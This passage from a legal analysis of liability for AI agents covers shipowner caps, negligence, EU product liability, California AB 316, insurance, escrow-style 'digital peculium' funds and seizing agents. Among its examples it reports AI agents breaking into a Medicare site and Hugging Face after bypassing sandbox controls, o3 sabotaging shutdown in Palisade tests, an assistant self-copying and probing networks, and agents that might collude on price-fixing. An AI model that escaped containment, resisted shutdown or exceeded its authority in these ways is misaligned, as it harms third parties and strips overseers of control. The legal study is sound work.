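Carey asks whether these rules would work for ships that are steered from land or navigate themselves. The owner of such a ship could generally claim the convention cap like any other owner, but it is less clear who else could. A remote-control centre may be an independent contractor that watches over ships for several owners. In *The Stema Barge II* (2021), the English Court of Appeal read "operator" narrowly and held that a company whose staff had handled an uncrewed barge at its anchorage did not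 qualify. Carey concludes that a control centre may need more control over a ship than that company had to claim the cap as an operator, and that the convention does not cover developers of AI systems.

Carey also expects the owner's cap to become unbreakable when an AI system makes the decisions, because it will be impossible to find fault. That goes slightly too far, since an owner who kept using a system after learning that it steered towards small boats could still be reckless. Liability for collisions also depends on fault, so if nobody was at fault, the victim would recover nothing, with or without a cap.

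Fleets raise a further problem, because the convention sets a separate cap for each "distinct occasion". If one faulty instruction from a control centre causes three ships to collide with three others on the same night, the parties could dispute whether that was one occasion or three.

Carey wants the law to let remote operators limit their liability, partly so that victims can be sure there is insurance. A right to limit liability does not make anyone insure, so lawmakers would have to require insurance separately. Under the current convention, if a victim can prove a claim against the developer of a faulty navigation system, the developer could owe full damages while the shipowner who chose the system owes only a capped sum.

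## Who answers for an AI agent's harm under present law?

An AI agent is not a legal person and owns nothing, so anyone it harms must claim against a person or company. Outside shipping, developers and deployers generally have no liability cap like the shipowner's, so a court can order either to pay for all the harm a victim proves.

### Carelessness by the people behind the agent

Negligence is the most widely available claim. In California, for example, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The nursery whose plants died after the hotel's purchasing agent ordered pool chemicals could argue that the hotel should have checked orders for dangerous goods, and that the developer should have built in a check on delivery dates.

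Neither defendant escapes liability just because nobody predicted this exact chain of events. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk a deployer should guard against. Published reports of agents exceeding their instructions also make it harder for a firm to say it had no warning. Even a firm whose staff use agents without permission may be at fault, because directors must take reasonable steps to find out what is happening in their company.

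The nursery still has to show what a careful hotel or developer would have done, and that doing it would have saved the plants. The defendants hold most of the evidence, such as the agent's instructions, its logs and the developer's test results. Even with the logs, an expert may not be able to explain why the agent chose that delivery date. The hotel and the developer can blame each other, and both can blame the driver who left the drums by the fence.

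Proof is easier when the mistake is plain to see. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because he should have applied before flying. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Moffatt only had to show what the chatbot had told him, not how it worked.

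### When the agent's act counts as the firm's own

A claimant can also argue that the law should treat the agent's act as the firm's own, which works well for contracts. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, cites American statutes that recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" without human review. The necessary intent comes from the firm's decision to use the agent for buying and selling. The chemical supplier can therefore claim the price from everything the hotel owns, not just from the £20,000 in the agent's account. A Roman supplier had a similar claim against a master who had put a slave in charge of a shop.

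It is harder to say what an agent has authority to do. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user hasn't said which platforms the agent may use, whether it may delegate work to other agents, or when it should ask for approval. A Roman master could tell customers about limits on authority by hanging a notice in front of the shop, but sellers who deal with an AI agent usually cannot see its instructions.

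For injuries, the nearest equivalent is vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. It would help the nursery a great deal, but it requires a wrong by an employee, and an AI agent isn't a person. The standard American definition of agency, which Kolt quotes, likewise describes a relationship between one "person" and another. Gervais and Nay would still attribute the agent's conduct to the people or companies behind it. They note that courts already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds.

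If courts accepted this for injuries, they would need a test for when software has done wrong, such as whether a human buyer would have been careless to place the same order. The nursery could then recover from the hotel even if the hotel had supervised its agent properly. Without such an extension, the nursery has to prove that the hotel or the developer was at fault, or find another ground for a claim.

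In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's software for screening job applicants had discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him pursue a claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, without deciding whether any discrimination had occurred. The alleged agent was the company, which can pay damages, rather than its software. If the theory succeeds, applicants will be able to sue the developer as well as the employers who used its software.

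### Software as a product

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, so these rules largely did not apply to it. Gervais and Nay find that courts in recent AI cases have begun to analyze software as a matter of product design. One example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful death case against a chatbot provider.

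The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, defines software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that first reach the EU market, or first go into commercial use there, on or after that date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive.

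According to the explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer even if customers only use the system through the cloud. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A deployer counts as a manufacturer if it sells somebody else's agent under its own brand, but not if it only uses the agent.

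Claimants must still prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive eases this burden in several ways:

- Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product lacks a legally required means of recording its operation.
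- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions. They can also generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

The directive covers only some losses. Suppose the hotel is in France and a defect in its purchasing agent causes each of the losses below.

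| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The chemicals burn a hotel guest | Yes |
| The chemicals destroy a neighbour's private garden | Yes |
| The chemicals destroy the nursery's stock | No, because it is business property |
| The agent deletes a guest's family photographs | Yes |
| The agent deletes the hotel's accounts | No, because they are business data |
| The agent wastes a customer's money on a bad purchase | No, because the loss is purely financial |

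The last row matters for agents that shop or trade. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the client, and that the directive doesn't make sellers liable for lost money. Customers would have to rely on their contract or on national law. The nursery would also need a claim under national law to recover its £200,000 loss.

Where the directive applies, neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude what a manufacturer owes the injured person. France could not, for example, cap a developer's liability to the burned guest at the balance of the agent's account. But member states may set up compensation schemes for victims who recover nothing because the liable firms are insolvent or nobody is liable. A fund for AI agents could therefore add to a manufacturer's liability but not replace it.

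### The directive that Europe dropped

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, like the nursery's. The directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission saw little chance that governments would agree, and the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records the formal withdrawal in October 2025. Each country's own law still governs fault-based claims (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

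A year later, the withdrawal was again in dispute. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main regulation on AI safety. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. But the Act relies on safety duties and fines, and a fine, like the deodand, does not compensate the victim.

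The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants the new law to cover testing and development as well. The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap there, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. That defence may cover an experimental agent that escapes from a laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

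### The defence that California ruled out

California took a narrower step with AB 316. Under *California Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor signed the bill in October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), and Baker Botts notes that it took effect on 1 January 2026.

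The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, but noted that Air Canada had tried it. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The final text expressly allows such evidence.

In California, AB 316 would prevent the hotel from defending itself by blaming the agent. The hotel could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the leak, or that the driver was at fault. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said it would not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. The bill also doesn't give victims a new source of payment.

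### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe the agent had seen any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents ran on experimental models that were supposed to stay inside a test environment.

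Although these agents acted without human approval, a responsible company is easy to name. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both developer and deployer. But identifying the company can take time. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI took months to disclose the Medicare breach. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

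The state filed that complaint, *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, on 16 November 2026. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, despite knowing the models were dangerous. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times but publicly disclosed only 27 cases. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation.

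No court has ruled on these allegations, but OpenAI had already acknowledged in an August report that its models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems. The court therefore has to decide whether OpenAI's testing and public statements broke California law, but not whose agents they were.

The state is suing for unfair business practices and public nuisance. It wants court orders against the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and the return of money that OpenAI improperly obtained. It also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways. The penalties would go to public funds, and Hugging Face would need a separate claim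 to recover its losses.

### Where claims run out

Four kinds of case are much harder.

The first is an agent whose deployer nobody can trace. If someone rents a server under a false name and runs an agent on it, the victim may have a valid claim but nobody to bring it against. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. The EU directive helps a little with products bought through a distributor. If the victim cannot identify a responsible firm in the EU, the distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. This does not help when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer. The victim might trace the model's developer, but would still have to prove that the developer was careless or the model defective. Some writers therefore want a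 register of agents.

In the second case, the victim knows who is liable but the deployer is insolvent. A firm could put each agent in a separate company with few assets, as many shipping groups do with ships. Neither AB 316 nor the EU directive requires deployers to carry insurance, and the directive leaves compensation schemes optional.

A third problem arises with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and change. Suppose a university releases a model, a hobbyist removes its safeguards, and a small firm builds the altered version into a delivery agent it sells. The EU directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may well not apply to the university or the hobbyist. The firm would be liable for defects in the software it built in. But if a second hobbyist had released the delivery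 agent for free, the victim might have no one to sue under the directive.

A firm that substantially modifies a commercial AI model and then supplies it counts as the manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it had not changed. This defence is harder to apply to an AI model than to a car with a new engine, because further training can change parameters throughout the model.

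Finally, agents from several firms may cause harm together. The hotel's agent might order the chemicals from a seller's agent, which books a courier's agent, without any of them checking that someone will be there to receive the drums. If a guest suffers burns and can show that two of the agents were defective and caused the injury, the EU directive lets the guest recover the full loss from either manufacturer, and the manufacturers can then argue over how to divide the bill. But each may insist that its own agent worked properly and blame the others. *Law at the Speed of AI* raises the more troubling possibility that agents from different firms might cooperate by unlawful means such as price-fixing. If no human at either firm agreed to fix prices, it is unclear how far the usual rules on agreements between competitors would apply.

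### Will ordinary law adapt?

Gervais and Nay argue that treating an agent's conduct as the conduct of the people or companies behind it achieves the practical aims of proposals for AI personhood, without making AI a legal person. They accept that agents can act in ways nobody specifically planned, and their experiments tested whether agents would keep pursuing a goal after repeated failures and invent new negotiating strategies. They still think a firm's decision to deploy such a system can be enough to make the firm responsible. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce was similarly confident that English law can assign responsibility for harm caused by AI. The Law Commission has raised legal personality for AI as an option for discussion, not as a recommendation.

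Kolt is less confident, because employers can influence human agents by rewarding, monitoring and suing them, and these methods may fail with AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, very quickly and on a large scale. But this mainly casts doubt on whether deployers can control their agents. A victim can still sue a deployer who lost control, and the difficulty of control may even be a reason for stricter liability. Kolt himself wants new technical and legal infrastructure to support liability.

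*Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and argues that courts act too slowly and too long after the event to deal with agents. Its authors are promoting their own system for registering agents, so they have an interest in finding present law inadequate. Slowness alone isn't a convincing objection, since the families of the workers killed in Baltimore waited about two years for the last settlements and still received money. The paper's argument about evidence is stronger, because a court may be unable to establish whose agent acted, and on what instructions, if nobody recorded it at the time.

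The optimists are probably right about cases like Moffatt's, where the victim can identify a solvent company and show what its system did. Courts could also develop rules for altered models and chains of agents, because those cases mostly require choosing between known parties. But new rules cannot help victims identify an anonymous deployer or collect from an insolvent one.

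## How would a fund set aside for an AI agent work?

If the deployer of an AI agent goes bankrupt, a fund that it set aside beforehand might still pay the agent's victims. Several lawyers and computer scientists have proposed such a fund, often calling it a digital peculium, after the fund that a Roman master let a slave manage. In practice it would be a deposit, a guarantee or an insurance policy for a particular agent. The proposals differ most on whether the deployer still owes anything once the fund is empty.

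### From trading software to the digital peculium

In SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), the English technology lawyer Andrew Katz described a detailed scheme for programs that bid in online auctions or trade shares. An exchange can manage such programs by making every member sign the same framework agreement, but Katz thought this "walled garden" kept out too many traders.

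Under his scheme, the owner of an unregistered agent would be strictly liable for whatever it did. An owner who registered the agent and provided a ring-fenced fund would have limited liability. The register would show who owned the agent, how large the fund was and which claims might still fall on it. For each deal, the two sides would agree on the most it could cost. That sum would stay earmarked until both sides were satisfied or the time limit for claims ran out.

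Suppose the hotel's purchasing agent has a fund of £20,000 and open orders that could cost up to £12,000. A new supplier can see that £8,000 is uncommitted, and can ask for cash if the agent's order is larger. Roman suppliers had less information. Katz asks how they knew the size of a slave's fund, and what stopped the master from emptying it before judgment. The praetor's rule on bad faith gave them some protection against a master who did this.

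Katz expected exceptions to limited liability for fraud and for dangerous goods that killed or injured somebody. The claim of the nursery next to the hotel would fit neither exception, because the nursery lost only plants. But his article deals with commercial debts, such as contract debts, and doesn't make clear whether the cap would apply to a neighbour's claim.

Pagallo (2011), in *Killers, fridges, and slaves*, applied the idea to robots. He worried that people would not use robots if a robot's deals could ruin them. A fund would limit owners' losses and assure those who dealt with the robot that they would be paid. Pagallo recognised that the peculium does not deal with harm to third parties, and expected a new form of no-fault liability to cover it. He suggested softening that liability with compulsory insurance, or with a cap equal to the robot's fund plus any such insurance. Even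 careful owners would then pay something, but if the cap also protected careless owners, their victims could recover less than they can today.

Heine and Quintavalla trace the digital peculium to Pagallo's 2013 book, *The Laws of Robots*. In *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, Izumo compares the digital peculium with possible rules for a self-driving taxi. Izumo argues that a robot could have a fund without being a legal person, and calls the fund a "chrysalis" institution for supervising robots until they become truly autonomous.

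Leibo and colleagues emphasize compensation more. They describe something like an escrow account, with registered capital or insurance to cover the harm an agent may cause. They describe the Roman fund as a cap on liability, but they do not say that a modern deployer's liability should be limited to the account's balance.

| Proposal | What backs the fund | Main purpose | What the owner owes beyond the fund |
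|---|---|---|---|
| Katz | A deposit, later partly replaced by insurance | Paying trading partners | Nothing, apart from fraud and some injuries |
| Pagallo | The robot's own fund, perhaps with compulsory insurance | Paying trading partners, and possibly accident victims | Nothing on most contracts, and perhaps nothing for accidents |
| Heine and Quintavalla | A sum fixed in advance, with insurance for accidents | Paying trading partners | It depends on what the owner authorised and gained |
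| Leibo and colleagues | Registered capital or insurance | Paying for damage | Left open |

### The terms of the fund

The deployer is the obvious party to pay into the fund, since it chooses the agent's job and keeps the profits, but it is not always at fault. In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect liability to fall mostly on developers and providers when an AI system is not good enough for its task or pursues the wrong goals, and they expect users to be liable for misuse. If only the deployer pays in, its money will sometimes cover a developer's mistakes, so the rules should let the deployer recover that money from the developer.

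The size of the fund is harder to decide. Roman noxal surrender capped the owner's liability at the slave's value. Deibel (2021), in *Back to (for) the Future*, expects the ceiling on AI insurance to follow the technology's market value or the financial benefits it brings. These values are poor guides to how much harm an agent can do. For example, an agent that costs £50 a month can order chemicals that destroy £200,000 worth of plants.

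For contracts, the agent's spending limit is a better guide. If it can have at most ten orders open, each for no more than £5,000, a fund of £50,000 covers the price of all of them. The damage from an accident has no such limit, so the size of the fund would have to depend on the agent's work. An agent that orders chemicals, for example, needs a larger fund than one that orders stationery.

If the hotel kept the money in its own name, its other creditors could claim it, as a Roman master's creditors could claim a slave's peculium. A trustee or other independent holder would therefore have to keep the money for claimants, on terms that still apply if the hotel becomes insolvent and that stop the hotel from withdrawing it at will.

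The rules must also set the order in which creditors are paid. A Roman master deducted what the slave owed him before most outside creditors got anything. A deployer could try to do the same by charging the agent for computing time and deducting that debt first, and the rules should forbid this.

Suppliers and accident victims may compete for the fund too. In the example of Katz's register, £12,000 of the £20,000 is already earmarked for suppliers. If they are paid first, only £8,000 is left for the nursery. Suppliers can protect themselves by asking for cash, which is a good reason to pay the nursery before them, as maritime law generally does for collision victims. But then suppliers could no longer rely on the balance shown in the register. Separate funds for contracts and accidents would avoid this problem.

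A payment from the fund leaves less for the next victim. A Roman creditor could sue again if the slave's fund grew, but the master had no duty to refill it. Leibo and colleagues mention bank accounts that deactivate when the money runs out. A stricter rule would stop an agent from taking new work as soon as its fund fell below the minimum.

When the hotel retires the agent, it will want its money back, but a drum might start leaking months after delivery. Roman creditors had a year to sue the master after the slave died or left his control. A trustee could hold the money until the ordinary time limit for claims had passed, usually six years in England. Replacing the underlying model should not count as retirement, because otherwise a routine update would release the fund.

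Copying an agent creates a problem that never arose in Roman law. If the hotel runs fifty copies of the agent on one fund of £20,000, each supplier may think the whole sum is available to cover its own order. The register would have to link every copy to the same fund and show the copies' combined debts.

### Escrow, bonds and insurance

In escrow, a neutral party holds the deployer's cash and releases it when agreed conditions are met. With a bond, a bank or insurer promises to pay claimants up to a fixed sum if the deployer does not, and then recovers the money from the deployer. With insurance, the insurer bears the loss in return for a premium.

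Suppose the law requires the hotel to provide £200,000, and its agent then causes £150,000 of harm for which the hotel is liable. The yearly costs below are illustrative.

| | Escrow | Bond | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost before any accident | £200,000 of cash tied up | £4,000 a year | £6,000 a year |
| Who pays the victim | The escrow holder, with the hotel's money | The hotel, or the issuer if the hotel does not | The insurer |
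| Who bears the loss in the end | The hotel | The hotel, or the issuer if the hotel is bankrupt | The insurer, apart from any excess |
| Main danger for the victim | The sum is too small | The issuer disputes the claim or fails | The policy excludes the claim, or the insurer fails |

Escrow offers victims the most certainty, but few small firms can afford to lock up that much cash. Earlier writers had proposed either a deposit or insurance, and Katz wanted to move gradually from a deposit to insurance. A financial institution would at first demand the whole sum as a deposit. As it learned how risky the agent was, it would accept a smaller deposit and an annual fee. The hotel might start with £20,000 in cash and later keep only £5,000 on deposit, with an insurer guaranteeing the rest.

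Insurance can cover larger sums because many policyholders share the losses. It works less well when they all have accidents at once. Weil and colleagues point out that many applications may depend on the same model and fail together. If 1,000 hotels use the same faulty purchasing agent, their insurer may receive hundreds of claims in a week. The worst AI accidents could also cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which may be more than insurers can cover.

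Weil and colleagues still want the law to require insurance for some uses of AI, partly because people who misuse it may have too little money to pay for the harm. Deibel also favours compulsory insurance, backed by a compensation fund, and calls such arrangements digital equivalents of the peculium. The label is a little misleading, because insurance helps policyholders pay but does not by itself reduce what they owe.

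### What insurers sell now

In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that let AI agents act on their behalf. According to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026), the policy covers the business's own losses and claims by other people. It applies when, for example, an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces unsafe outputs.

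The hotel's chemical order would fit that description if a manager was supposed to approve it and never did. If the agent was free to place the order, the hotel might have to argue that a badly timed delivery was an unsafe output. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which in American insurance usually means that no state guarantee fund will pay claims if the insurer fails.

Rosanes (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* that Cowbell's policy covers situations that standard cyber and general liability insurance does not. AI exclusions are spreading in those standard policies, so a firm may wrongly think its ordinary insurance covers its agents.

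Other companies sell narrower cover. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) lists Armilla AI, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL, which insure against risks such as false outputs and models that perform badly. MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their cyber policies. One difficulty is that an agent that breaks into a system on its own may not fit the usual definition of an attacker.

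Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, wants to combine insurance with supervision. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor raised $10 million to monitor its customers' agents, block bad actions and put its own money behind the remaining risk. In Britain, Tokio Marine HCC and Adrian Flux have launched home insurance for humanoid robots. The policy includes liability cover, according to Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026).

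These policies add a source of payment without capping what the deployer owes. But liability insurance normally pays only when the policyholder is liable, so the nursery would still need a valid claim against the hotel. And where insurance is voluntary, a careless firm with few assets can go without it.

### Which Roman action fits which agent?

Heine and Quintavalla want AI law to offer a range of remedies, like the six Roman actions, so that a deployer's liability depends on how it uses the agent. Suppose an agent with a £20,000 fund orders £50,000 worth of kitchen equipment and has no other debts.

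| What the hotel did | Closest Roman action | What the hotel owes the seller |
|---|---|---|
| It confirmed this order to the seller | *Quod iussu* | £50,000 |
| It put the agent in charge of buying for the kitchen | *Institoria* | £50,000 |
| It gave the agent a fund but no authority for such purchases | *De peculio* | £20,000 |
| It gave no authority, but used £12,000 worth of the equipment in its kitchen | *De in rem verso*, together with the fund | £32,000 |

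In the last case, the hotel owes £12,000 for what it gained, and the fund pays £20,000 towards the other £38,000.

Heine and Quintavalla associate *quod iussu* with a slave who carried out a single order. But the creditor had to have relied on the master's word, so the hotel would owe the full price only if it confirmed the order to the seller. An employee's typed instruction to the agent would not be enough. Deibel thinks this action would be easy to apply to AI but inefficient, because requiring specific approval would bring back the walled garden that Katz wanted to avoid.

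For an agent that runs a line of business, Heine and Quintavalla would hold the owner liable for the tasks it is supposed to perform. If it did something else, liability might pass to the producer or programmer. An agent meant to buy kitchen equipment is clearly doing its job if it orders ovens, but not if it buys shares. Many disputes would fall between these cases, and the seller may have no way of knowing the agent's role.

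They apply the claim for benefits more widely than the Romans did. When a human and an AI system work so closely that nobody can tell which made a mistake, the owner who profited would compensate the victim and could then pursue the producer. The same would apply to agents that fix prices together. But if a group of booking agents overcharged guests by £100,000 and one hotel gained £30,000 of that, the guests could recover only £30,000 from that hotel under the Roman measure.

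Heine and Quintavalla also draw on the *actio tributoria* for price-fixing. The owners of all the colluding agents would pay into a pool, which a court would divide among the victims. This may be a good idea, but it is mostly new, since a Roman master shared out his own slave's trading stock and did not pay into a pool with other masters.

They also suggest that the law could start with limited liability for AI and develop fuller liability later. But Roman creditors started with no claim against the master, while the hotel's supplier can often already claim the full price. A cap would take away part of the supplier's claim, so a digital peculium that started with one would be substitute liability, unlike the Roman original.

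### Where the comparison breaks down

The peculium paid people who had chosen to deal with a slave. A supplier can look up an agent's fund and refuse to give credit, but the nursery doesn't learn that the agent exists until the plants die, and most people whose computers an agent might attack are in the same position. Publishing the size of the fund doesn't protect them, so the law would have to require a large enough fund in advance.

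Noxal surrender is a closer Roman precedent for such cases because it dealt with theft and damage. Deibel compares compulsory insurance to noxal surrender. The modern rules on oil tankers are a better model because they require insurance and let victims claim directly from the insurer.

Roman masters also had to answer only for debts the slave had incurred and wrongs the slave had committed. It is hard to say when software has done wrong, so Heine and Quintavalla suggest looking for "mistakes" or "unpredictable behaviour". Unpredictability would be a poor test for payment, because a purchasing agent that always picks the cheapest delivery date is predictable but can still have chemicals delivered when nobody is there to store them. It would be simpler for the fund to pay whenever the agent's action caused the harm, unless the victim was to blame.

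A slave who hoped to buy his freedom had a reason to look after the fund, which also helped his creditors. Heine and Quintavalla think that legal incentives can influence the producers and programmers of AI but not AI systems themselves. A developer could perhaps train an agent to protect its balance, but the agent might also learn to resist valid claims. Giving an independent holder control of payments is safer.

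### The objection from slavery

In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) criticises Katz and Pagallo for drawing on the law of slavery. He argues that legal systems are free to create funds and limited companies without it, and that discarded slave laws are "not the strongest case to be made" for creating them.

Deibel writes that studying how the Roman rules worked is not a defence of slavery, which the article calls immoral. Heine and Quintavalla deny that Roman law is a blueprint, and stress that slaves were thinking and feeling human beings, unlike AI systems. On this view, modern lawyers borrow only the structure of the remedies, such as who could sue and up to what limit.

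That is a fair answer to the charge of defending slavery, but the Roman structure itself favoured masters. A modern law need not copy it. The precedent also cannot show that a fund would work for AI agents.

Chesterman would rather strengthen existing liability, make AI code traceable and require financial security for harm the AI may cause. His last proposal is close to a digital peculium without the cap on liability. The hotel would have to set money aside for the nursery, and would still owe whatever the fund could not cover.

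## Can an AI agent be identified, seized or shut down as a ship can be arrested?

If nobody has set money aside for an AI agent, the people it harms might try to seize the agent itself, as collision victims seize ships. Seizure works for ships because a ship is one identifiable thing, it has to come within reach of a court, it is worth money, and its owner suffers by losing it. Most AI agents lack at least one of these features, and an agent built on freely copied software may lack all four.

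### Which agent did it?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody knows whose agent approved the connection.

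AI agents lack two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification would tie an agent's action to the human behind it. "Thick" identification would tell one agent from another by grouping together the pieces of software that pursue the same goals. Thick identification is much harder because agents work in swarms, combine models from several companies, change piece by piece as their owners update them, and may exist for only a few minutes. They can also copy themselves, and nobody can reliably read their goals from their parameters.

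Suppose the hotel runs fifty copies of its purchasing agent, and one of them orders the pool chemicals. A court could seize that copy, but the other forty-nine have the same flaw and would keep buying. Seizing all fifty would shut down the hotel's purchasing over a single order.

Arbel and colleagues want thick identification so that the law can deter agents directly. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty does not care about her, punishing Anna will not stop Betty. But if each twin is content as long as either succeeds, the law has to punish both. A penalty on an AI agent would likewise have to fall on whatever set of software shares a goal.

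A victim who only wants payment needs to identify the owner, not the particular ship or agent that caused the harm. India arrested a sister ship that had never carried the munitions, since a link to the owner was enough. The nursery next to the hotel likewise has to show that the agent was the hotel's, but not which of the fifty copies placed the order. Even this can be difficult, because anyone who might be liable has a reason to make their agents hard to trace, and starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company.

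### What could a court take?

Unlike a ship, an agent can work from almost anywhere. Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, suggest that an agent might make legal decisions in Singapore, make financial decisions in Delaware, and process data in Ireland. A court that can't reach the whole agent might still reach something the agent uses.

| What the court takes | Does this stop the agent? | Does it pay the victim? |
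|---|---|---|
| A robot's hardware | Yes, unless the software also runs elsewhere | Yes, up to the resale price |
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | Only if the court gets every copy | Only if a buyer would pay for them |
| A bank account | Only if the agent needs that money to run | Yes, up to the balance |
| A crypto wallet | Only if the agent needs that money to run | Yes, if the court can get control of the wallet |
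| Passwords and other credentials | It shuts the agent out of those services | No |
| Access to computing | Yes, until the agent finds another supplier | No, apart from any refund of prepaid fees |

A delivery robot comes closest to a ship, because an officer can take it away and the court can sell it. Stopping an agent that exists only as software usually raises no money. If the court cuts off the hotel agent's computing, for example, that raises nothing for the nursery. Seizing money may not stop the agent either. If the court empties the hotel agent's £20,000 account, the agent can keep working as long as the hotel pays its computing bill.

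Crypto is harder to seize than a bank balance, because whoever holds the wallet's secret key controls the money. A court needs the key, or help from a company that holds it. Cowen and Pearson consider agents that create their own currency. They point out that it would be worthless to the agents unless they could exchange it for computing, hardware and energy, which humans sell for ordinary money. Courts could intervene through those sellers, though they might not be able to recover what the agent had already hidden.

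### Why a copy is a poor hostage

Unlike a Roman master who gave up a slave in noxal surrender, a hotel that surrendered a copy of its purchasing agent would keep the original and could replace the copy in seconds. The nursery would receive software it could have rented for £50 a month. If the law let the hotel hand over a copy instead of paying £200,000, the hotel would always do so.

To make the owner lose anything substantial, the court would have to take every copy and forbid the owner to use the software again. That would be a large loss for a developer that had spent $100 million training a model, and a buyer might pay a good price for the exclusive right to use the model. But the hotel only rents its model. The court couldn't sell the developer's property to pay the hotel's debt, and the developer would go on renting the same model to other hotels. If the developer had published the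 weights for anyone to download, nobody would pay much for them.

The agent might conceivably have something to lose too, even if its owner does not. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy and that, once shut down, they would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. This suggests that some models resist shutdown less when other copies of them survive. If so, seizing one copy of many would be a weak threat to both the agent and the hotel.

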